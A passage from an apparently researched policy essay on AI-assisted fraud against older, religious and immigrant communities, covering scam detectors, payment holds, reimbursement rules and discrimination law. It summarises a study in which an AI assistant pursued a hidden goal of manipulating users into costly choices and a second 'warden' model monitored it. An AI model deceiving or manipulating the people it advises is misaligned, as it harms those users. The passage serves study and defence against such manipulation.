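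Ordinary outreach probably misses some of the people most at risk. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention, United States, 1999-2023*, from RTI International, which helped run the postal trial, notes that isolated older people are unlikely to see leaflets handed out at senior centers and libraries. A church visitor or a Korean-language radio station might reach some of them.

Clergy are well placed to warn members about impostors. A pastor can announce that the church never asks for gift cards or transfers by email, and that anyone who gets such a request should phone the office on the number in the bulletin. A more convincing AI-written email doesn't weaken this advice, because the member doesn't have to judge the email. A cloned voice doesn't weaken it either, as long as the member makes the call.

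Warnings about investments are harder to deliver through church leaders, since the pastor or a deacon may be one of the investors. A warning from someone who speaks the same language and lost money in an earlier fraud might work better than one from a regulator or a church leader, but this is a guess.

It would be feasible to find out. Because members talk to one another, researchers would have to randomize whole congregations. Suppose each has 100 participating members and a warning cuts the share who respond to a harmless test scam from 20% to 15%. Randomizing individuals would take about 900 people per group. If members of the same congregation behave somewhat alike (a correlation of 0.02), the number needed is

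900 × (1 + 99 × 0.02) ≈ 2,700 people per group,

or about 27 congregations with the warning and 27 without. That is within reach of a large denomination or a state regulator.

### Detectors and advisers during a conversation

A tool that reads a whole conversation can detect things a message-by-message filter can't, such as a new friend whose job keeps changing. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built one from openly available LLMs. It keeps a running summary of the chat, checks it more often as the threat rises, and gives users short advice in their chosen language.

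The system flagged all 83 conversations in a collection of real romance frauds, half of them by the sixth message. The typical conversation was 469 messages long. In a second set of 278 conversations, the system caught 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 honest chats (2.7%).

The collection of romance frauds contains no honest conversations, so a program that flagged everything would also get a perfect score. After only six messages, someone flattering a stranger on a dating site behaves much like a scammer. But most of the honest chats in the second set came from standard research collections, and only 15 were written to look suspicious.

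Even a 2.7% false-alarm rate is a problem when scams are rare. If 1 in 100 new conversations is a scam, then 10,000 conversations include 100 scams and 9,900 honest chats. The system would catch 98 of the scams and flag about 264 of the honest chats, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A lonely person who gets three false alarms about real friends may ignore the next one, even if it is correct.

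The system reasons in English but gives its advice in the user's language. An older Korean speaker could therefore read the warning, but this does not show that the detector would recognize a scam written in Korean.

A warning also has to change what people do. In *ScriptMind*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) played 98 people in South Korea a simulated call from a supposed prosecutor and asked them at five stages how suspicious they were. One group got no help, another got a single alert when the caller asked for financial information, and a third got AI predictions of what the caller would say next throughout the call.

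| Average suspicion | AI predictions | Single alert | No help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caller asks for financial information | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 |
| Caller issues a summons | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 |

Running predictions and a single alert both raised suspicion late in the call, when it matters most. The predictions were hardly more effective than the alert, and one well-timed alert is much easier to provide. Participants knew beforehand that the call might be a scam, so they were already suspicious, and none had to decide whether to hang up or pay. The researchers note that a scammer can explain a warning away, for instance by producing forged court papers.

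The strongest result so far comes from an AI "warden," a second model that reads a chat and privately advises the user. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people used an AI assistant to make decisions about hiring, investing, a business pitch and access to their files. In half of each person's conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as steering them into a fund with high fees. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The largest drop, 45 percentage points, was in the investment task.

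The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it watched, so people may not need the newest AI to protect themselves from it. However, when the assistant was honest, users with a warden followed its good advice 8.6 points less often. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated honest advice to accept some risk for a better return as manipulation.

In half of the manipulative conversations, the assistant was given the user's personality scores and experience with investing, programming and chatbots. This made no clear difference to its success. The estimated effect ranged from a 19-point drop in success in the hiring task to a 20-point rise in the business pitch, but each task had only about 60 manipulative conversations, so differences that large could easily be due to chance. A warden might work less well against the personalization that matters in affinity fraud, such as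 a true detail about Saturday's fundraiser, because it cannot determine who else could have learned that detail.

The participants' average age was 30, and their money wasn't at risk. A warden also has to be able to read the chat, but scammers already move victims to private messaging apps. A scammer who learns about the warden will presumably ask the victim to turn it off.

### Pauses and checks before payment

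A pause before payment works even when no one has spotted the lie. It gives the victim time to calm down, phone a relative or, if the caller posed as a grandson, see the real one come home. Personalization shouldn't weaken it much, since the pause lasts just as long however convincing the story is.

Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In the United States, brokerage firms can hold a suspicious withdrawal by a customer aged 65 or over for 15 business days, and longer if they report it to the authorities. They must also ask customers to name a trusted contact, someone the firm can call with concerns. (Whether a bank may treat customers differently because of their age is a separate legal question.)

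No randomized trial of payment holds or trusted contacts seems to exist. The best evidence comes from the economists Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi, who compared US states that passed laws at different times to enlist financial firms against elder abuse. Suspected cases of financial exploitation fell by a few percent after the laws passed. The laws combined holds with reporting duties, so the study can't isolate the effect of the holds.

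AI can also make a pause less effective. Fraudsters coach victims on what to tell the bank, and an LLM can keep messaging a victim day and night through a three-day hold for a few dollars. The pause helps most when the victim spends it talking to someone else, which is why the trusted contact matters. In romance baiting, however, the victim may already have been lying to relatives for weeks.

A short pause probably does very little against affinity fraud. Margarette Dominique's bank manager asked whether she knew the man she was paying, and she did. Three more days would probably not have helped, because the church members she could have consulted were recommending the investment.

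Confirmation of payee compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. Large UK banks introduced it in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. It is useful against an email that gives a new account number for the church roof fund, because the account will usually be in a stranger's name. A scammer can't use AI to change that name, but can use it to write an excuse ("our treasurer's account, while the bank sorts out ours"). The check doesn't protect victims who know whose account they are paying.

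### Who bears the loss

Since October 7, 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Firms can refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rules cover transfers between UK accounts but not cash, cards, payments abroad or cryptocurrency, so they leave out much of the money victims lose to romance baiting.

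In the first nine months of mandatory reimbursement, to June 2025, firms returned 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that 62% was returned in 2023 under earlier voluntary arrangements. The 2023 figure covers all such losses, not just eligible ones, so the improvement is somewhat smaller than it looks.

It is unclear whether the reimbursement rules reduced fraud. UK Finance reported that cases of this type fell 20% in 2024 and losses fell 2%, but the rules applied for less than three months of that year. In the first half of 2025, cases were 8% lower than a year earlier, while losses were 12% higher. Banks may have become better at stopping small frauds, or fraudsters may have moved toward richer victims. Without a comparison group, the totals can't separate these explanations from the effect of the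 rules.

In principle, liability should make banks more willing to use the pauses described above. Suppose a £10,000 transfer has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and a phone call to the customer would prevent half of such frauds. The call would then save £50 on average. A bank with no liability gains nothing from making it, while a UK bank that bears half the loss gains £25. The UK bank will therefore make a call that costs £20 but not one that costs £40, even though both would save more than they cost. Splitting the loss between the sending and receiving banks gives each a reason to act, but a weaker one than it would have if it bore the full loss.

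The UK rules do not cover the social media and phone companies through which many scams arrive. The European Union and Australia have taken different approaches.

| | Who is responsible | When they pay | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Sending and receiving payment firms | Almost automatically, up to £85,000 | In force since October 2024 |
| European Union | Payment firms, and online platforms in some cases | When a fraudster impersonates the customer's payment firm; platforms owe payment firms if they knew of fraudulent content and left it up | Provisional agreement in November 2025 |
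| Australia | Banks, telecoms and digital platforms | When they fail in their duties to prevent, detect, disrupt or respond to scams | Act passed in February 2025; duties start sector by sector |

The Australian act allows fines of around A$50 million, but a victim has to show that a company failed to meet its obligations, which is much harder than showing that a fraudster took the money. The EU agreement's impersonation rule would help someone who paid a fake bank employee but not someone who paid a fake pastor. In the United States, federal rules protect customers mainly when someone else makes a payment without their permission, so a victim tricked into sending money usually has no right to get it back from the bank.

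Personalization doesn't weaken a victim's right to reimbursement and may strengthen the claim, since it is harder to call someone negligent for believing a message whose details were all correct. Time limits are a bigger obstacle for victims of affinity fraud. UK customers have 13 months from their last payment to claim. The typical Ponzi or pyramid scheme in the SEC cases studied by Deason and colleagues ran for about three years, so someone who invested once at the start would probably still have believed in it when the deadline passed.

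## Anti-discrimination law and laws protecting vulnerable people

Some laws, unlike the UK reimbursement rules, distinguish between scammers who reach a victim by chance and those who pick a victim for being old, devout or foreign. An anti-discrimination claim requires proof that someone treated people worse because of a protected trait, such as race or religion. Laws on vulnerable victims depend instead on how well the victim could resist and whether the offender took advantage. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with lenders, employers and violent criminals in mind, so the laws fit online fraud badly.

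### Reverse redlining

Redlining means refusing to lend in a neighborhood because of the race or ethnicity of the people who live there. Reverse redlining means offering credit to the same people on unfair terms. In the United States, plaintiffs usually challenge reverse redlining under the Fair Housing Act, which covers homes and home loans, or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers credit of every kind. Both ban discrimination based on race, religion and national origin, but only the ECOA covers age. Quimbee's *Matthews v. New Century Mortgage Corp* summarizes a suit that older single women brought under both acts, accusing a lender of putting false information on one woman's loan application and using similar tactics on the others.

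In *Hargraves v. Capital City Mortg. Corp* (2000), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required plaintiffs to show that the loans were unfair and predatory, and that the lender either intentionally targeted people by race or caused a disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately hurts one racial group, regardless of intent. The plaintiffs included the Greater Little Ark Baptist Church, which borrowed against the building where it held services and faced eviction less than five years later.

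The evidence of targeting in that case looks a lot like affinity fraud. The lender sought out brokers who worked mainly with Black customers, handed out flyers in Black neighborhoods and opened its offices there. A photograph of its president with the Reverend Jesse Jackson and a former mayor, Marion Barry, hung just inside the entrance. The plaintiffs alleged that it was there to persuade Black customers to trust him. The lender argued that it hadn't discriminated, because nobody had shown that it gave other people better terms. The judge rejected this argument because it would excuse any lender that cheated only Black people, and let the discrimination claims go forward.

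A later case went to a verdict. According to the Second Circuit's *Jean Robert Saint-Jean et al. v. Emigrant Mortg. Co., Inc. et al* (2025), Emigrant offered refinancing to New Yorkers with credit scores below 600 and a lot of equity in their homes, without asking about their income. A missed payment could raise the interest rate to 18%. Felipe Howell, a retired man in Queens, had $424,000 of equity in his house when he borrowed $200,750 in February 2008. He couldn't afford the payments, and 18 months later Emigrant bought the house in foreclosure for $1,000.

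The homeowners proved targeting mainly with Emigrant's own records. Between 2005 and 2008 the company spent 76% of its advertising budget in four newspapers with mostly Black or Hispanic readers. It tracked its spending in "Haitian" and "Caribbean" newspapers but kept no such figures for white readers. In 2016 a jury found that the loans discriminated by race, and a second jury awarded four of the eight plaintiffs $722,044 in total. The Second Circuit upheld the judgment in February 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to hear Emigrant's appeal in January 2026, according to *Combating Predatory Lending in New York City* by Relman Colfax, the law firm that represented the homeowners.

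The homeowners sued years after the usual deadline, and the court allowed it because they couldn't have known about the discrimination sooner. Someone who sees a targeted ad can't know who didn't see it. Jean Robert Saint-Jean became suspicious only in May 2009, when he noticed while waiting in foreclosure court that the other Emigrant borrowers were also people of color. Victims of an online scam rarely meet, and an ad in a social media feed is harder to find years later than one in a newspaper.

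### Colony Ridge

The federal government brought its own reverse redlining case in December 2023 against Colony Ridge, which sold land north of Houston. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor describes it as the Justice Department's first such case under the two acts. The company advertised mostly in Spanish but supplied the key documents only in English. It allegedly misled buyers about flooding and about whether the lots had water and sewer connections, according to *Fair Housing Takeaways From Colony Ridge Settlement* (2026) by Ofak and Serafin, two lawyers who advise lenders. It charged interest of about 10.9% to 12.9% when typical rates averaged about 2.4% to 4.1%, and it didn't check whether borrowers could repay. More than 30% of the loans were in foreclosure within three years, according to Justice Connection's *Colony Ridge Settlement Endangers*, and the company could then resell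 the lots.

A judge let most of the case proceed in September 2024. In February 2026 the Justice Department and Texas settled with Colony Ridge, which denied wrongdoing. The company agreed to spend $48 million on drainage and other infrastructure and $20 million on law enforcement, to provide documents in both languages, and to check borrowers' ability to pay. The settlement included no fine and no money for past buyers. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that only 6% of the 183 housing and civil enforcement settlements the department had announced since 2018 contained no money for victims.

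Judge Alfred Bennett asked in April why a case about defrauded buyers should end with money for police. The Justice Department then went ahead with the settlement without his approval, and no court will supervise it. Bennett closed the case later that month with an order that criticized the settlement as unconnected to the complaint, as Martínez reports in *Judge Slams $68M DOJ Deal As He Ends Colony Ridge Suit* (2026).

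The settlement also requires buyers to show certain forms of identification or a valid visa, and the police it funds must have authority to enforce immigration law. Eight civil rights groups told the court that this could lead to the detention or deportation of the people the lawsuit was meant to help. Colony Ridge has said the deal gives immigration agents no special access to customer information. Even so, an immigrant deciding whether to report a predatory lender could reasonably conclude from this case that reporting is risky and won't bring money back.

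### The retreat from disparate impact

Disparate-impact claims matter because they don't require proof of intent, which companies seldom put in writing. The court gave the Emigrant jury a three-step test. The plaintiffs first had to show that the loans caused substantial harm to Black or Hispanic borrowers. Emigrant could then show that the practice was necessary for a legitimate purpose. If it did, the plaintiffs could still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would have served the same purpose.

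The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test from its ECOA rules in April 2026, effective July 21. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intent. Under earlier leadership, it had filed a brief supporting the homeowners in the Emigrant case.

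The National Fair Housing Alliance and others are suing to overturn the rule, but they didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. Written arguments run until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

The Fair Housing Act has changed less. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency can't overturn that ruling. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, has proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the question to the courts. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Some state laws still allow these claims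 for ordinary credit.

Plaintiffs can still bring reverse redlining claims under the ECOA if they can show intent, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the CFPB's new rule. The rule also still covers lenders who intentionally use a neutral-looking criterion, such as language, as a proxy for ethnicity. A lender who deliberately targets Haitians with bad loans is therefore as liable as before, provided there is evidence of intent.

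The change matters more for automated advertising. The audit of Facebook described earlier found some signs that deceptive ads reached Hispanic users more often even when advertisers had not chosen an audience. If such ads were for bad loans, the old test might have supported a claim even if no one meant to discriminate. Now a plaintiff would need to sue under the Fair Housing Act or a state law, or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the ECOA.

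### Frauds without a home or a loan

Most scams fall outside both acts because the victim borrows nothing and no home is involved. Fake prizes, romance-baiting platforms and Ponzi schemes take money the victim already has. Linda Fisher's *Target Marketing of Subprime Loans* (2010) discusses racially targeted consumer fraud and reverse redlining together. The two look alike to victims, but only reverse redlining involves a lender they can sue.

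Even a fake loan may fall outside the ECOA, although a company that makes a real loan at 18% can be liable under it. The act applies to creditors, meaning roughly people who regularly take part in decisions about credit. A scammer who collects a fee and never lends anything makes no such decisions.

The ECOA can apply to businesses other than banks when victims borrow to pay them. In *Carroll v. Walden University*, students accused an online university of aiming misleadingly priced doctoral programs at Black and female applicants, who then borrowed to stay enrolled. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2022, and the university settled for $28.5 million in 2024. An investment promoter who arranges loans so that church members can invest might face a similar claim.

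### Section 1981

Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens." It covers private contracts of all kinds, so it could apply to a fake investment even if the fraud didn't involve a home or a loan. Victims can seek punitive damages as well as the money they lost.

Section 1981 covers race but not age or religion. The Supreme Court has interpreted race to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics, so Haitian or Korean victims could use the law. Jewish victims probably could too, since the Court has treated Jews as a race under a companion statute. Seventh-day Adventists could not use it on the basis of their religion alone.

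Plaintiffs also have to prove intentional discrimination, and since a 2020 Supreme Court decision they have had to show that they would not have suffered the loss but for their race. That is difficult in affinity fraud. A Korean investment adviser who defrauds Korean clients may have chosen them because she knew them. If she would have cheated equally trusting clients of any background, their ancestry didn't cause the loss in the sense the Court requires.

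LLMs could make discrimination claims even harder to prove. Someone who runs the same scam in 30 languages can argue that he singled out no group and only addressed each one in a language its members understood, so each group's claim gets weaker as he targets more groups.

### Is affinity fraud a hate crime?

Law professor Lisa Fairfax argued in a 2003 article, *The Thin Line Between Love and Hate*, that affinity-based investment fraud is a hate crime. Many hate-crime laws depend on whether the offender selected the victim because of race, religion or another listed trait, and don't require proof that the offender disliked the group. Affinity fraudsters select victims by such traits, and the harm spreads beyond the people who lose money, as it does after a racist attack. A later study of Madoff's victims by Gurun and colleagues supports the point about wider harm, because it found that distrust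 of investment advisers spread through affected communities.

One objection to treating this kind of fraud as a hate crime is that the fraudster may choose victims for convenience, not out of hatred. A deacon who cheats his own congregation picks its members because they trust him, and he may like them very much. Calling his fraud a hate crime could weaken a label meant partly to condemn bigotry. It could also discourage reporting, since members already reluctant to turn in a respected elder may be more reluctant if he would face a hate crime charge.

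Some courts and prosecutors have accepted Fairfax's interpretation of selection. In 1993 the US Supreme Court upheld a Wisconsin law that raised the penalty for offenders who chose a victim because of race. In New York, a judge ruled in 2007 that prosecutors could bring hate-crime charges against men who had lured a gay man in order to rob him, allegedly because they expected him to be an easy target. New York's law also covers victims chosen because they are 60 or older, and The New York Times reported in 2010 that prosecutors in Queens were using it against people who defrauded older people.

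Fairfax's argument is stronger as a reading of such laws than as a description of most affinity frauds. When a scheme spreads by word of mouth, the fraudster often meets people through their religion rather than choosing them because of it. The argument fits better when an outsider studies a minority and targets it because its members distrust the police or can't get ordinary credit. That offender profits from their minority status, whatever he feels about them. Federal prosecutors can't use the main hate-crime statute in either case, because it requires actual or attempted bodily injury.

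### Longer sentences for vulnerable victims

Federal judges can lengthen a fraud sentence without any finding of discrimination. The US Sentencing Guidelines assign each crime an offense level and add two levels if the defendant knew or should have known that a victim was unusually vulnerable because of age, physical or mental condition, or another particular susceptibility. They add two more if there were many such victims. A separate provision adds three levels if the defendant chose a victim because of race, religion, national origin or certain other traits, which do not include age.

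| Finding | Standard of proof | Level | Suggested sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 24 | 51–63 months |
| Vulnerable victim | More likely than not | 26 | 63–78 months |
| Chosen for race, religion or origin | Beyond a reasonable doubt | 27 | 70–87 months |
| Many vulnerable victims | More likely than not | 28 | 78–97 months |

Proving discriminatory selection therefore requires stronger evidence than showing that many victims were vulnerable, and it can lead to a shorter sentence. A prosecutor who could seek either finding has little reason to seek the discrimination finding, except to have a court recognize that the group was targeted.

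Under the guidelines' commentary, the vulnerable-victim increase doesn't apply to someone who sells fraudulent securities to the general public and happens to have a senile buyer. Trusting a fellow church member probably isn't enough by itself to make someone unusually vulnerable. But appeals courts have applied the increase to telemarketers who went back to people who had already paid once, as the mailing-list companies helped their clients do.

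AI could make it easier to prove that a scammer should have known a victim was vulnerable. If a woman tells a scammer's chatbot that she has memory problems and the chatbot keeps asking for money, the chat log records both. The scammer could argue that he never read the log, but a court might reject that defense because he set up the software to pursue whoever answered.

A separate federal statute allows up to ten additional years in prison for fraud by phone, email or text message that targets people over 55 or has at least ten victims over that age. Under the second condition, prosecutors do not have to prove whom the scammer meant to target.

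### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation." The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behavior in a way that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. Authorities therefore don't have to prove intent or wait until someone has paid.

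The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 include financial loss as a possible harm. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how easily the victim can reverse it and how vulnerable the victim is. A loss of €1,000 might therefore be significant for someone on a small pension but not for someone with large savings.

One of the guidelines' examples is AI that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity by targeting them with deceptive personalized offers or scams. In that example, the target's age alone isn't enough. Many older people recognize scams as well as younger people do, so an authority may have to show what weakness the system exploited. The guidelines also say that loneliness, which anyone can experience, is not in itself a specific social or economic situation. Romance baiting aimed at lonely people may instead fall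 under Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the target is.

Article 5(1)(b) doesn't list religion or ethnicity, but the Act's preamble mentions ethnic and religious minorities as examples of people whose social or economic situation may make them vulnerable. The provision therefore probably covers a scam aimed at poor migrants, but probably not one aimed at a prosperous congregation, however carefully the software imitates its pastor, because the members' situation doesn't make them easier to exploit. Article 5(1)(a) would again be the better basis for that case.

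The ban in Article 5(1)(b) has applied since February 2025, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue have been possible since that August. No authority appears to have announced a penalty under it, partly because governments were slow to appoint the responsible authorities and partly because a scammer who uses AI is already committing fraud, which police can prosecute under older laws.

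The ban in Article 5(1)(b) may be more useful against companies that sell tools to scammers. In the American mailing-list cases, prosecutors had to prove that Epsilon's managers knew their clients were committing fraud. A company that sold AI for finding confused pensioners in Europe could violate the ban through its product's effect, even if its managers had avoided learning what clients did with the names.

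### The EU's limits on targeted ads

The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting ads using profiles built from sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin, religion or health. In a 2022 privacy case, the EU's highest court held that information counts as sensitive even if it reveals such a trait only indirectly, so data showing that someone follows a church's page could count. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target EU users by their membership in LinkedIn groups, after questions from the European Commission and a complaint that the practice could reveal sensitive traits.

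Neither age nor language is sensitive data under these rules, so the Act allows an advertiser to target everyone over 65, though platforms may not show minors any ads based on profiling. The Act does help with the problem the Emigrant borrowers faced, because the largest platforms must keep a public archive showing each ad, who paid for it and the main criteria used to target it. A journalist or community group can search the archive for loan ads in a particular language. However, the archive relies on advertisers' account details, which can be misleading because scammers often use stolen accounts.

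### A fake loan in Haitian Creole

An invented case shows how these laws work together. A man in New Jersey who speaks no Haitian Creole has an LLM write Facebook ads in it for a $10,000 loan from a lender that doesn't exist. He aims the ads at people aged 50 and over in Brooklyn. Facebook doesn't let US advertisers target credit ads by age, so he labels them as something else. He uses software to chat with everyone who replies and to request a $1,200 "insurance fee" before the loan can go out. He takes $180,000 from 150 people. Nearly all of them are of Haitian origin, and 90 are over 55.

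| Law | Who could face a case | What they would have to prove | Prospects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair Housing Act | The scammer | That the loan involved a home | Poor |
| ECOA | The scammer | That he was a creditor and chose people by origin or age | Poor, because he never lent |
| Section 1981 | The scammer | That victims would have kept their money but for their ancestry | Uncertain |
| Federal fraud law | The scammer | That he used electronic messages to carry out a deliberate fraud | Good |
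| Federal sentencing increases | The scammer, once convicted | That victims were vulnerable, or at least ten were over 55 | Good on age, uncertain on vulnerability |
| New York hate-crime law | The scammer | That he chose victims largely for origin or age | Fair |

In the case most likely to succeed, prosecutors would not have to prove why the defendant chose Haitians. They would need his payment records, the ads and a few witnesses. Under New York's hate-crime law, they would also have to prove why he chose his victims. The age setting and language of his ads would help them do so. If each theft exceeded $1,000, the hate-crime finding would raise the maximum sentence for each from four years to seven.

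The best evidence of his reasons may be what he typed into the LLM. A request for ads that would appeal to "older Haitians the banks have turned down" would be the same kind of evidence as Emigrant's internal emails. A court could order the AI company to hand over the record if the company still had it. If he had asked only for ads in the ten languages with the cheapest clicks, there would be no such evidence, and he could say that he had targeted people based on the platform's prices.

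The 150 victims would also want to sue a defendant that can still pay damages, such as Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta would argue that Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what others post, covers ads. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the law doesn't protect Meta from claims that it broke its own promises to users about fighting scam ads. These are contract claims, so the victims' origin would be irrelevant.

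If he ran the same ads near Paris, the AI Act would apply even though he was abroad, because it covers AI whose output people in the EU use. The authorities would have to show that his chatbot exploited the victims' age or economic situation. Targeting people whom banks have refused is close to the Commission's example of predatory financial ads aimed at people in desperate financial situations. Facebook would break the Digital Services Act only if it had used data revealing that users were Haitian. An ad that spread because Creole speakers clicked on it would be a borderline case, since clicks can reveal origin indirectly.

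### When protection discriminates

Anti-discrimination principles also apply to defenses against fraud. Banks and brokers treat people differently by age or origin when they hold payments because a customer is old or because the money is going to a particular country.

The case for age-based holds is that older people stand to lose more, while a mistaken hold usually delays a withdrawal by a few days. The US rule for customers aged 65 and over lets a broker hold a withdrawal only if the broker reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer.

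One argument against age-based payment holds is that, in surveys, older people lose money to fraud about as often as younger people. A 70-year-old buying an apartment could also lose it because of a hold that a 60-year-old would not face. Having to justify one's own spending is humiliating, and it may teach customers to lie to the bank, as scammers want them to. A 64-year-old with the same savings as an older customer gets less protection for no good reason. A hold triggered by the size of the payment and whether the recipient is new would protect both.

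The law mostly lets banks decide whether to treat customers differently by age. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on age discrimination covers credit but not a customer's own deposits. In the United Kingdom, age discrimination in services is generally illegal, but financial firms may consider age if they base their risk assessments on relevant information from a reliable source. Survey data on losses by age might meet that standard, but a manager's assumption that older people are gullible should not.

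Fraud filters that flag remittances are a harder case, because the people they delay are often poor and their relatives may need the money that day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a transfer company handles 10,000 payments to Haiti a month, of which 10 are fraudulent. The company could hold every payment to Haiti over a certain amount, or only large payments to someone the customer has never paid before.

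| Filter | Payments held | Frauds stopped | Payments held per fraud stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large payments to Haiti | 2,000 | 8 | 250 |
| Large payments to new recipients | 300 | 7 | 43 |

The company can fairly argue that the first filter stops one more fraud and that the victim is probably Haitian too. A filter that ignored the country might miss a wave of scams that send money there. But to stop that one fraud, the first filter delays 1,700 more payments a month, nearly all of them legitimate. Under the three-step test that the Emigrant jury heard, the second filter would be strong evidence that a less discriminatory practice was available.

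However, Americans whose payments the company delayed would have trouble using that test. Remittances are neither home loans nor credit, and Section 1981 requires discriminatory intent, which filtering payments by destination country doesn't clearly show. The federal retreat from disparate impact therefore protects companies that use fraud filters carelessly, as well as careless lenders.

European law gives them a better chance. EU law bans indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin in services, and the EU's highest court applied that ban to an anti-fraud measure in 2015. An electricity company in Bulgaria had mounted meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, but at eye level elsewhere. The court said preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the practice would be unlawful if a less harmful measure could achieve it or if the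 harm to residents was disproportionate. A transfer company that held every large payment to Haiti would face the same tests.

Regulators could answer some of them by requiring companies to report how many honest payments they hold, by the customer's age and the destination country. The EU AI Act doesn't require this. It classes AI that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which will bring duties to check for bias, but it exempts AI that detects financial fraud.
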